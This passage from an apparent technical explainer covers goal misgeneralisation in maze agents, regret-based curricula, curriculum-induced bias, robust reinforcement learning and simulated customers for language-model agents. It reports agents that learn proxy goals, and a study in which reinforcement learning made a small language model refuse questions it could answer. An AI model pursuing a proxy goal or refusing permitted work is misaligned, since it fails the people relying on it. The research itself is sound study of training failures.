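With these figures, the corner policy is certain to fall outside the tolerance only when α reaches 0.0125, because its training loss is then more than 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.01. Partial failures can stay within the tolerance even at a much larger α. If a tenth of the training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese in a tenth of those mazes loses at most 0.01.

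The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that training will produce it. A mouse that goes to the cheese also meets the tolerance and scores slightly higher. A perfect optimiser would choose that behaviour whenever α is above zero. By the earlier test for telling a bad specification from bad generalisation, this is mainly a generalisation failure, because the intended behaviour scores at least as well in training.

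### Why a low maximum regret rules it out

Under the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best possible minimax regret also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels deployment contains.

This proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then use the best behaviour for each level and have zero regret on all of them. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore 0, and a policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on each level. Its average return on any mixture of levels is then at most 0.01 below the best possible, as with the earlier bound on specification error.

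| Policy | Loss in training | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | at most 0.005 | more than 0.8 |
| Any policy within 0.01 of minimax regret | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

(α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8.)

The corner policy may score better in training than a policy that satisfies the second theorem, so an engineer can't tell from training scores which one training has produced. But the corner policy's largest regret is above 0.8, and an adversary looking for high regret can expose it with a single maze where the cheese isn't in the corner.

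The second proof uses neither α nor the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. The paper also proves a converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. This is because one of those mixtures consists entirely of the level where the policy's regret is highest.

### Three grid worlds

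Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three sets of randomly generated 13-by-13 mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a cell, and the wrong goal is the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

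The researchers varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomisation and two regret-based curricula, robust PLR and ACCEL. Robust PLR replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL also edits them. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had found that randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. The share needed evidently depends on the task, so a designer can't infer it from results on a different task.

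The regret-based methods mostly still worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned to seek the cheese when α was 1 per cent, and some did at even lower shares. They succeeded, as the theory predicts, because distinguishing levels made up a far larger share of the levels they replayed than of the random draws. The same methods did badly when the researchers made them select levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. For most values of α, about 80 per cent of the mazes they then kept in Cheese in the Corner had no route to the cheese, and the agents performed poorly even with the cheese in its usual place.

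Agents scored poorly on test levels because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. Those that missed the cheese elsewhere still did well when it was in the corner, and when it wasn't, they reliably reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where the wrong goal is harder to measure, the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Carrying more than three suggests that it collected more than it needed, because no test level has more than three chests.

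A run with a regret-based method took about twice as long as one with randomisation. To check whether randomisation just needed more time, the researchers extended its training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. This helped when α was 0.1 per cent. At lower values of α, randomisation still did worse than most regret-based methods had done in 200 million steps. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each setting had only three training runs, but extra computing time doesn't explain the whole difference.

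One trained mouse from each setting was tested in a fixed maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Even with the better methods, some mice went to the cheese in most positions but had "blind spots" where they ignored it.

### A misleading regret estimate in Keys and Chests

ACCEL's results depended heavily on how it estimated regret. The realistic estimate was the highest return that any attempt had achieved on a level, minus the current policy's average return there. For comparison, the researchers wrote programs that calculated the best possible return exactly. With these exact values, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments at every α above zero that they tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

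With the realistic estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. A mouse can open at most three chests whether a level has three or ten, but it is much less likely to come across them by chance when there are only three. If it usually opens two chests on a ten-chest level and has once opened three, the estimated regret is 1. If it spends its time gathering keys on a three-chest level and always opens just one chest, the estimate is 0, although a better policy would open two more.

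An adversary that relies on this estimate will select the ordinary levels over the ones that would correct the mouse. ACCEL can then make many similar copies of the levels it selects, so an error in the estimate affects more of the training than with robust PLR. The measurements support this explanation, because this was the only environment where the realistic estimate did not make distinguishing levels more common than in random draws.

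The exact calculation does not solve the problem for practical tasks. For each level of Keys and Chests, the program evaluated 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. If designers could evaluate every option in a warehouse this way, they would have little need to train a policy. Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, including in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

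### What tips training towards one goal

The first theorem leaves out inductive bias, which can decide which goal an agent learns when two goals earn nearly the same return. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal when it depends on simpler features or provides reward more often than the true goal.

In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers created such a bias on purpose. The mouse's input consists of several grids, and they showed the dish's position in six of them but the cheese's in only one. When they showed the dish only once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low α. The regret-based methods did about equally well with either input. The experiment therefore shows that regret-based methods can overcome a bias towards the wrong goal, but it provides little evidence about how often such biases arise on their own.

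The direction of a bias is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a larger study. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then tested each with 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. The agents' choices were also consistent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often.

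Brown and Young trained most of these agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, the agent's existing preference for it hindered learning about the new one. This could matter for curricula. If a mouse is first trained on mazes with the cheese in the corner, a few later mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not fully undo what it has learned. Brown and Young didn't test that case, because they changed the rewarded object between stages and kept the goal fixed within each one.

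Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, separate the choice between policies from the learning of skills. They trained a small language model to respond to school science questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on A alone then raised accuracy on A from 40 to 63 per cent and lowered it on B from 40 per cent to zero. The model could clearly still answer the questions, but training had made it respond as Alice, who refuses those labelled B.

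Their mathematical model of this process treats the agent as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and lets training adjust only the weights. Suppose policies i and j both earn the highest training return r*, and the whole mixture averages R̄. Then their weights change so that

d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄)

As long as some weight remains on worse policies, r* − R̄ is positive, so whichever of the two starts with more weight increases its lead. If α were 0, a slight initial preference for the corner would therefore grow, even though going to the cheese earns the same reward.

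The same model suggests why a small positive α helps so slowly. If the mixture contains only a cheese policy and a corner policy, the logarithm of their weight ratio shifts towards the cheese policy at a rate of 2w(1 − w)Δ, where w is the cheese policy's weight and Δ is its advantage in training return. If going to the corner reduces the return by 0.8 on a distinguishing level, Δ is 0.004 at α = 0.005 and 0.8 when every training level is distinguishing. At the same weights, the shift is therefore 200 times slower at α = 0.005. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this calculation illustrates the effect but does not forecast training time.

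### What the guarantee assumes

The second theorem covers only levels in the parameter space, and a practical method must also be able to find them. When α was 0, robust PLR could not replay a distinguishing maze because random draws never produced one. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so they couldn't create one either. When edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the right goal even at α = 0. So a search can make up for a very poor starting distribution, but someone first had to make the cheese's position adjustable, which already suggests that it might matter.

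The reward also has to be right on the distinguishing levels. Suppose a programmer who has only seen cheese in the corner writes code that rewards the mouse for entering the corner cell. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the corner policy has zero regret under that reward and going to the cheese has high regret, so minimising regret would teach the wrong goal more thoroughly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such unusual cases, which designers have had the least reason to check. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in these cases, much as inverse reward design does.

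The mice in these experiments saw the whole maze, which satisfies the assumption that the policy can see the level. When levels look alike but need different actions, as in the earlier T-shaped mazes, the guarantee weakens to

loss in deployment ≤ ε + g

where g is the lowest achievable maximum regret over all levels minus the lowest average regret achievable on the deployment levels. Suppose the parameter space includes mazes with cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. The best it can do is guess, for a regret of 0.5. If deployment contains only mazes with the cheese in plain view, where a regret of 0 is possible, g is 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.51. It still excludes a mouse that loses 0.8 by going to the corner, but a different wrong goal that costs 0.4 per level could pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a possible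 repair from Beukman and colleagues, which goes on reducing regret on the other levels once the highest regret can't fall any further.

Even when all these conditions hold, regret measures only the distance from the best possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that such a measure can't separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They propose comparing an agent's value V with two other reference points. The first, V₀, is the value of never deploying the agent. The second, V⊥, is the value of a simple course of events that has no connection to what people want, such as a city's building blocks in random positions. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

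V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥)

Suppose the existing world has a value V₀ of 5 and an arbitrary world has a value V⊥ of 0. If the best possible value is 10, an agent with a regret of 4 achieves 6, which is better than having no agent. If the best possible value is 6, an agent with the same regret achieves only 2, which destroys 60 per cent of the difference between V₀ and V⊥.

A small bound on regret can therefore still allow serious harm. If a return of 1 means success and 0 means a disaster, a policy with a regret of 0.01 on every level may cause a disaster in one episode out of a hundred. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

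## What a curriculum cannot repair and what it can distort

Bounds on regret cover only the levels that a simulator can produce. If a warehouse simulator can't represent a wet floor, a robot can master every level and still skid on a real wet floor. PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL can't fix this, because they only choose among levels in the space the designer supplied. Their choices can also make training worse, by giving the agent a wrong estimate of how often events occur or by returning it to levels where it has nothing left to learn.

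### Levels outside the parameter space

With a curriculum, the designer no longer has to specify the distribution of levels, but must still specify the space they come from. For example, the designer doesn't have to decide how often floors should be wet, but must make wet floors possible. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) says the whole approach promises success in the real world only "given a sufficiently expressive design space".

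The new problem is often easier than the old one. An engineer can extend the friction range downwards to cover wet floors without measuring how often floors get wet, but someone has to think of wet floors first.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) shows how little practice helps when the simulator lacks something important. In its experiment, a language model wrote and revised a program that makes a robot plug in a charger. In one condition, the model watched demonstrations, built a simulation of the set-up, and improved its program over ten rounds in four parallel copies of that simulation. The finished program failed in all 30 real trials because it couldn't grasp the plug. The real depth camera has blind regions at close range and the simulated one had none, so further rounds in simulation would not have revealed the problem.

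A program that the model developed entirely on the real robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. When the model could also run simulated experiments whenever it had a question, its program succeeded in all 30, and development took 2.6 hours instead of 3.7. This kind of tool helped alongside real trials, although it had been useless as a substitute for them. The team ran each condition only once, and the failed condition also differed in when the demonstrations arrived, so the blind regions may not explain the whole difference.

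### Generated worlds

Some researchers try to enlarge the space of environments by having a model generate them. *SPADE* describes SIMA 2, a Google agent that sets its own tasks and learns new skills in worlds produced by Genie 3, a generative world model. *SPADE* trains a single model to write its own environments as runnable programs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects its levels by learnability, so methods for choosing levels carry over to these larger spaces.

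A generator can include a wet floor that no engineer thought to list. What the generator learned and the underlying physics then limit the range of environments. A program written for a simulator without fluids can lower the friction of a patch of floor, but it can't make water spread when a wheel crosses it. A video model might draw a convincing puddle but show the wheels gripping as well as they would on a dry floor. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested video generators and concludes that they overfit to simple synthetic shapes and struggle with the clutter and changing light of real scenes. The survey *World Models* (2026) still counts the simulation-to-reality gap among the biggest practical obstacles to using such models.

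A larger space also gives a regret-maximising search more false levels to find. Suppose a robot can slide through a shelf in one generated world. A policy that steers the robot round the shelf has high regret there, because going straight through would earn more reward, so the curriculum returns to that world until the robot learns to slide through. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it follows from the definition of regret.

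*SimEX* (2026) enlarges the simulator more cautiously, using real failures. After each trial on the robot, a coding agent replays the same policy in simulation and edits the simulator until the replay reproduces the relevant behaviour. The agent then tests several repairs in simulation before the next real trial. This method could add wet floors to a simulator that lacked them, but only after a robot had skidded on one.

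### Invisible ice

Even if the simulator can produce every real situation accurately, a curriculum changes how often each one occurs. Suppose 10 per cent of real roads have ice that a self-driving car can't detect. Driving fast gets a reward of 10 on a dry road and −30 on an icy one, while driving slowly always gets 5. A curriculum might put ice on half of its roads because a fast car does worst on ice.

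| Share of roads with ice | Average return, fast | Average return, slow | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (real roads) | 6 | 5 | Fast |
| 12.5% | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 50% (curriculum) | −10 | 5 | Slow |

The car learns to drive slowly everywhere and gives up 1 point per road, even though the simulator's physics and rewards are correct. In Dennis's terms, the curriculum has added a false claim about the weather.

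Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It matters only for features the agent can't infer from its observations, which they call aleatoric parameters. A car that could see the ice would drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones, however often each appeared in training, and would average 9.5 on real roads. Likewise, extra practice didn't harm the mouse in the cheese experiments, because it could see where the cheese was.

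Partial evidence doesn't remove the bias. After a history τ of observations and actions, the probability that the hidden feature has value θ is

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

and the curriculum changes the first factor, P(θ). Suppose the car has a sensor that gives a warning on 80 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of dry ones. If the sensor stays silent on a real road, the chance of ice is 2.4 per cent, so the car should drive fast. In the curriculum, silence leaves an 18 per cent chance of ice. That is above the 12.5 per cent at which slow driving becomes better, so the car learns to drive slowly even then.

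### Learning the real odds from unusual levels

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden feature at its real frequency and let the curriculum control everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. However, only a tenth of the training roads are then icy, so the car gets little practice at recovering from a skid.

Their own method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), keeps the extra ice but corrects what the agent learns from it. At each step of a level that PLR has selected:

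1. The agent chooses an action based on its history in that level.
2. The program draws an imagined current state according to how likely each state would be, given that history, in the real world.
3. It applies the action to the imagined state in a second copy of the simulator.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy using the reward and next state from the second copy.

In the road example, the curriculum may keep sending the car to icy roads, but when the car chooses to go fast, step 2 puts ice under it only one time in ten. The average reward it learns from is 6, so it learns to drive fast. In a longer task, the agent still reaches the difficult situations that PLR picked, such as the middle of a skid, and learns what to do there under the real probabilities.

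Jiang and colleagues first tested the problem in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors open, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70 per cent of the time and earns a reward of 3 when it is, for an average of 2.1. The banana is correct 30 per cent of the time and earns 10 when it is, for an average of 3. Robust PLR did worst, because its curriculum kept changing the correct fruit to the one the agent wasn't choosing. Domain randomisation used the right odds, but its agents had trouble learning to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1. Agents trained using PLR with naive grounding learned to cross more rooms and to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this game, since the hidden feature affects only the final reward.

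The second test used a version of CarRacing in which each track tile may have invisible, frictionless ice. In the assumed real distribution, an average of about 6 per cent of tiles have ice. The researchers trained ten agents per method and tested them on the Formula One circuits.

| Icy tiles in the test | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
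| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the real frequency of ice, naive grounding, which is far simpler, did as well as SAMPLR. SAMPLR did better when ice was much more common than expected, and the difference was statistically significant at ice frequencies of 40 per cent and above.

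Robust PLR had the opposite problem from the road example, because it showed its agents too little ice. Jiang and colleagues think ice-free tracks produced higher regret because larger returns are possible on them. A designer therefore can't assume that a curriculum's errors will make agents too cautious.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, and it needs the real frequency of the hidden feature. The designer therefore has to supply frequencies that unsupervised environment design was supposed to make unnecessary, though only for features that the agent can't observe. In the icy-track experiment, the program also calculated the chance of ice exactly, which would be much harder with real weather.

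### Regret that training cannot remove

Hidden features cause a second problem for regret-based curricula. In the T-shaped mazes described earlier, the agent can only guess, so its regret there remains the highest however long it trains. The adversary therefore keeps choosing those mazes, and the agent stops improving elsewhere.

Switching to learnability, p(1 − p), doesn't help, because an agent that guesses correctly half the time has p = 0.5, which keeps the score at its maximum of 0.25. Learning progress, which Li and colleagues used for their walking robot, should avoid this problem, because the average reward on a T-maze never changes.

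Beukman and colleagues keep regret but minimise it in stages. They call the resulting standard Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret.

1. Train until the agent's largest regret is as low as possible, and note which levels the adversary is using.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every history that could arise on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimise the largest regret on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other histories.
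4. Repeat until no levels are left.

In the example, the agent learns to guess in T-mazes, and the second stage trains it on ordinary mazes. The two stages don't interfere because ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the later stages never raise the overall maximum regret, and that the largest regret on the remaining levels can only fall or stay the same.

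Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a series of PLR buffers. It trains on each buffer for a fixed time and excludes levels that the agent couldn't tell apart from those in earlier buffers. In the maze experiment, PLR with exact regret values trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, where ReMiDi did better.

In a game with 64 levers, a policy can satisfy minimax regret while ignoring a visible answer. One lever pays 1 and the others pay −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, but all payoffs are then ten times larger. Guessing averages about −9.7 when the best possible return is 10, so no policy can avoid a regret of about 19.7. When the agent can see the correct lever, its regret is at most 2 even if it always pulls a wrong one, so ignoring the answer doesn't raise its maximum regret. PLR produced a policy that did this, while agents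 trained with ReMiDi pulled the correct lever every time they could see which it was.

The same pattern appeared with four simulated robot bodies. The adversary could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required an arbitrary action the robot couldn't identify. PLR spent most of its training on the second kind. In walking tests, ReMiDi raised the average return from −50 to 257 for a four-legged body and from 126 to 344 for a two-legged one.

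Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem, and they say it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy could do well on every level, while in others, rough estimates of regret may have hidden the problem. More accurate estimates, which helped the mice learn the right goal, could therefore make it worse. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine whether a given history could occur on a set of levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but a designer could not for a warehouse full of cameras.

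### The price of preparing for the worst

An agent can also lose average performance when training works as the designer intended. In the icy-road example, driving fast has a regret of 35 on ice, and driving slowly has a regret of 5 on dry road. The minimax regret policy drives fast on one road in eight, which gives a regret of about 4.4 on either kind of road. Its performance averages 5.1 on real roads, compared with 6 for always driving fast. Accepting the lower average in return for protection may be sensible if nobody knows how common ice is, but a designer who does know would be ignoring useful information by using this objective.

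In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) measured the downside of training to maximize the lowest return, an older and more pessimistic aim than minimax regret. They trained policies for five simulated bodies, then varied three physical properties of each, such as friction and torso mass. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is standard training with fixed physical values and 1 is M2TD3, which trains against the worst values it can find.

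| Training method | Score under the worst values | Average score over all values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |

M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomisation but improved average performance much less. RARL, whose adversary pushes the robot with external forces, did worse on average than no robust training. This may be partly because the test varied masses and friction, which RARL had not trained the robot to handle. Results also differed widely between runs and between robot bodies. In the worst case, M2TD3 scored far higher than domain randomisation on a four-legged body (1.00 against 0.06), but the two did equally well on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that Zouitine and colleagues describe as naturally well balanced.

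Robust training does not always lower performance when disturbances are rare or absent. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) trained policies to control a simulated pendulum whose motor sometimes reversed its commands. With few or no reversals, robust and ordinary policies scored almost the same. When a quarter of the commands were reversed, the robust policies scored about 125 to 130 points higher.

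Randomising over wide ranges can also make a policy overcautious, but narrow ranges may be worse. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with carefully tuned ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.35 with narrow ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also found that transfer did not improve steadily as the ranges widened, and that the best width depended on the task and the algorithm. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important physical properties first, then randomising only over the remaining uncertainty.

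A designer can also state the acceptable worst case directly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the ordinary return subject to a minimum return when an adversary disturbs the agent's observations. Their method puts more weight on robustness when the policy's return under attack is below the minimum, and less when it is above. In the icy-road example, each additional point of average return lowers the return on ice by 35, so setting a minimum would make that trade-off explicit.

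### When to get information from outside the simulator

On real roads, the car that learned to drive slowly earns 5 whether or not there is ice, so engineers can't tell from its own records that ice is rarer than it was in training. They would see a car that never crashes and always earns what they expect.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) studies this blind spot in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines. A policy computed from old sales data sets stock levels. If demand rises and a machine sells out, its records don't show how much more it could have sold. The operator can keep the old policy, update the simulator from ordinary sales, or experiment with other order sizes on some machines.

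Planned experiments earned 72 per cent more than the old policy, and updating from ordinary sales earned 51 per cent more, when demand shifted at most machines, the rise was hidden, and unsold stock was expensive. When only a few machines changed, updating from ordinary sales did best. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy gained more than about 3 per cent.

Experiments reduce earnings even when they find nothing. In the fleet, the reduction was about 2 per cent when demand had not changed and mistakes were expensive. Two methods that tried unusual orders on every machine, without a fixed budget, lost between 16 and 96 per cent in the same conditions. Parikh and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If using the untried action once loses at least c when nothing has changed, a test with false-alarm rate α and miss rate m has an expected loss of at least c(1 − α − m). For a test that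 raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and misses a real change 20 per cent of the time, the expected loss is at least 0.75c.

Real data are most useful when failures cluster. *Physical AI* advises engineers to break test results down by condition and collect more data where failures concentrate, such as on unfamiliar objects. If every wet-floor trial fails, a few hours on a wet floor will probably teach the team more than another month of simulated practice. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should also keep learning after deployment, because some situations will never have appeared in the simulator. But on real roads, the car would still have to drive fast sometimes to learn anything about ice.

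A better sensor can improve performance more than a better curriculum. Correcting the odds raises the car's average from 5 to 6, but letting it detect the ice raises the average to 9.5. Wang (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real Learning for Robot Manipulation*, uses this approach for a robot that helps people dress. The robot's policy is trained in a simulator, then adapted with a small amount of real data from types of sensing the simulator lacked.

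A system can also get this information by asking someone. If a road service knows where the ice is, a car that already has the right odds should give up as many as 3.5 points per road to find out. Some evidence suggests that the timing of help matters. In *ACE-CaP-0*, a language model that could request advice and demonstrations when it needed them produced a program that succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. When the model received all the help at the start, its program succeeded in 16 and took nearly twice as long to develop. This again compares single runs, and the help came during development, before the robot had to work alone. After deployment, a robot can usually stop and wait for an answer when it faces an unfamiliar bin, but a car can't do that once it has started to skid.

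## Language-model agents trained in simulated workplaces

An agent learns to ask for information only if asking improves its results in training. Many language-model agents now train on office work in simulated workplaces, where another language model plays the customer. If that customer supplies every detail in the first message, training gives the agent no reason to learn to ask.

### What a mock workplace contains

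*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulated workplaces, which range from web pages and desktop programs to coding projects and sets of business tools. Developers use them for much the same reasons that roboticists use simulators, and also because training agents in a real company might expose private data.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a typical simulated workplace that tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The agent has a database of mock bookings or orders, tools for reading and changing it, and a set of company rules. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected result and awards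 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

The agent never sees the customer's instruction, so it has to infer what the customer wants from the conversation and the tools' outputs. The problem is therefore partially observed, as it is for a robot arm that can't see how heavy a carton is.

According to Li and colleagues, methods for checking that such an environment works correctly are well established, but methods for checking its realism and variety are not. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a mock booking system cancels flights properly, but much less sure that its simulated customers behave like real ones.

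### Mismatches in language, tools and costs

The four channels of mismatch from robotics all have counterparts here. Liu and colleagues give examples of each.

| Channel | Typical mock workplace | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Clean requests in English | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts |
| Actions | A few clearly different tools | Overlapping tools, some with misleading names |
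| Transitions | Every tool call works at once | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies |
| Reward | Only the right result counts | Delays and fees count too |

One proposal is to randomise the mock workplace to expose its differences from the real one before deployment. For example, a tester could add a second tool with the right name but an empty description, or make the first call fail temporarily to see whether the agent tries again. In the experiments cited for this proposal, changes to the reward reduced performance most.

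In their most detailed example, an agent that receives a request in Chinese may understand it and choose the right tool, but the call fails because the agent fills in a field with a Chinese word where the software expects an English one. The table gives error rates, in per cent, from an earlier study of tool calling in several languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
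| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

GPT-5's error rate roughly doubled from English to Chinese, and Granite's rose tenfold. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5 fourth of five in English but first in Chinese. A company that used English scores to choose an agent for Chinese customers would therefore not have picked the best one. In Hickok's robot tests, by contrast, the simulator at least ranked the policies correctly.

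All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, although they had probably seen far less Igbo text. This fits better with the explanation about copied values than with difficulty understanding the request, since Igbo uses the Latin alphabet and many names may look the same as in English. None of the five is among the best current models, and newer ones may do better.

A tool's replies can also mislead an agent. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. When an agent attempts something impossible, the program replies "Nothing happens", whether the agent is in the wrong place or the object isn't there. Agents often take this to mean that they found nothing, when they have broken a rule.

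In one study, researchers had language models examine failed attempts and write a wrapper for the environment that gives agents the rules at the start and an explanation of each failed action. Success on ALFWorld, a simulated household, rose from 73.88 to 93.28 per cent for agents based on GPT-4.1, although neither the agents nor the household's rules had changed. Missing information, rather than poor reasoning, had caused many of the failures. The gains were smaller on other tests. Agents based on a much smaller model, for example, gained about 46 percentage points on ALFWorld but only about 6 on a test of multi-step tool use.

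A clearer environment tests reasoning more fairly, but it could widen the simulation-to-reality gap. An agent that has practised only with helpful error messages may struggle with a real booking system that returns only an error code. The wrapper that provides the helpful messages is safest if it is deployed with the agent.

### Customers who are too helpful

To find out how much simulated customers distort results, Zhou and colleagues replaced them with people. They recruited 451 adults online to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another. They then ran the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, and the automatic grader stayed the same throughout.

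The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, a gap of up to 14.2 percentage points. Most of the general-purpose models inflated the agent's score. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation lowered it, but this doesn't necessarily make them more realistic customers, because the researchers attribute the lower scores to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

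The conversations differed in several ways. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer more information than real people did. A simulated customer might open a return request with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a person might give only a first name. When things went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulated customers were more likely to politely suggest a different approach.

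Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared whole simulated customers and didn't vary helpfulness on its own, so it doesn't show how much of the 14 points each habit accounts for. The counts of these habits are also approximate, because the researchers made them by matching words and phrases.

The experiment measured test scores rather than the effects of training, but the earlier bin example suggests what training could do. Suppose an agent can either act at once or ask a question first. Asking first succeeds 97 per cent of the time, because a few customers lose patience. Acting at once always succeeds when the customer has given every detail, and half the time when one is missing. If 2 per cent of simulated customers leave out a detail, acting at once succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so training selects it. If 40 per cent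 of real customers do so, acting at once succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, 17 points less than asking first. In Dennis's terms, the simulation's 2 per cent rate is a false claim about real customers.

### Making simulated customers more realistic

A more capable model doesn't reliably make a more realistic customer. To compare them, Zhou and colleagues built an index that begins with many separate habits. If a habit occurs at rate M in the simulated customer and H in people, its score is

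100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For GPT-4o this gives 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The index combines four groups of habits with two other measures, which are how closely the agent's success rates match those it has with people and how closely the simulated customer's ratings match people's. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Apart from the GPT series, models that rank higher in general ability were not consistently closer to people.

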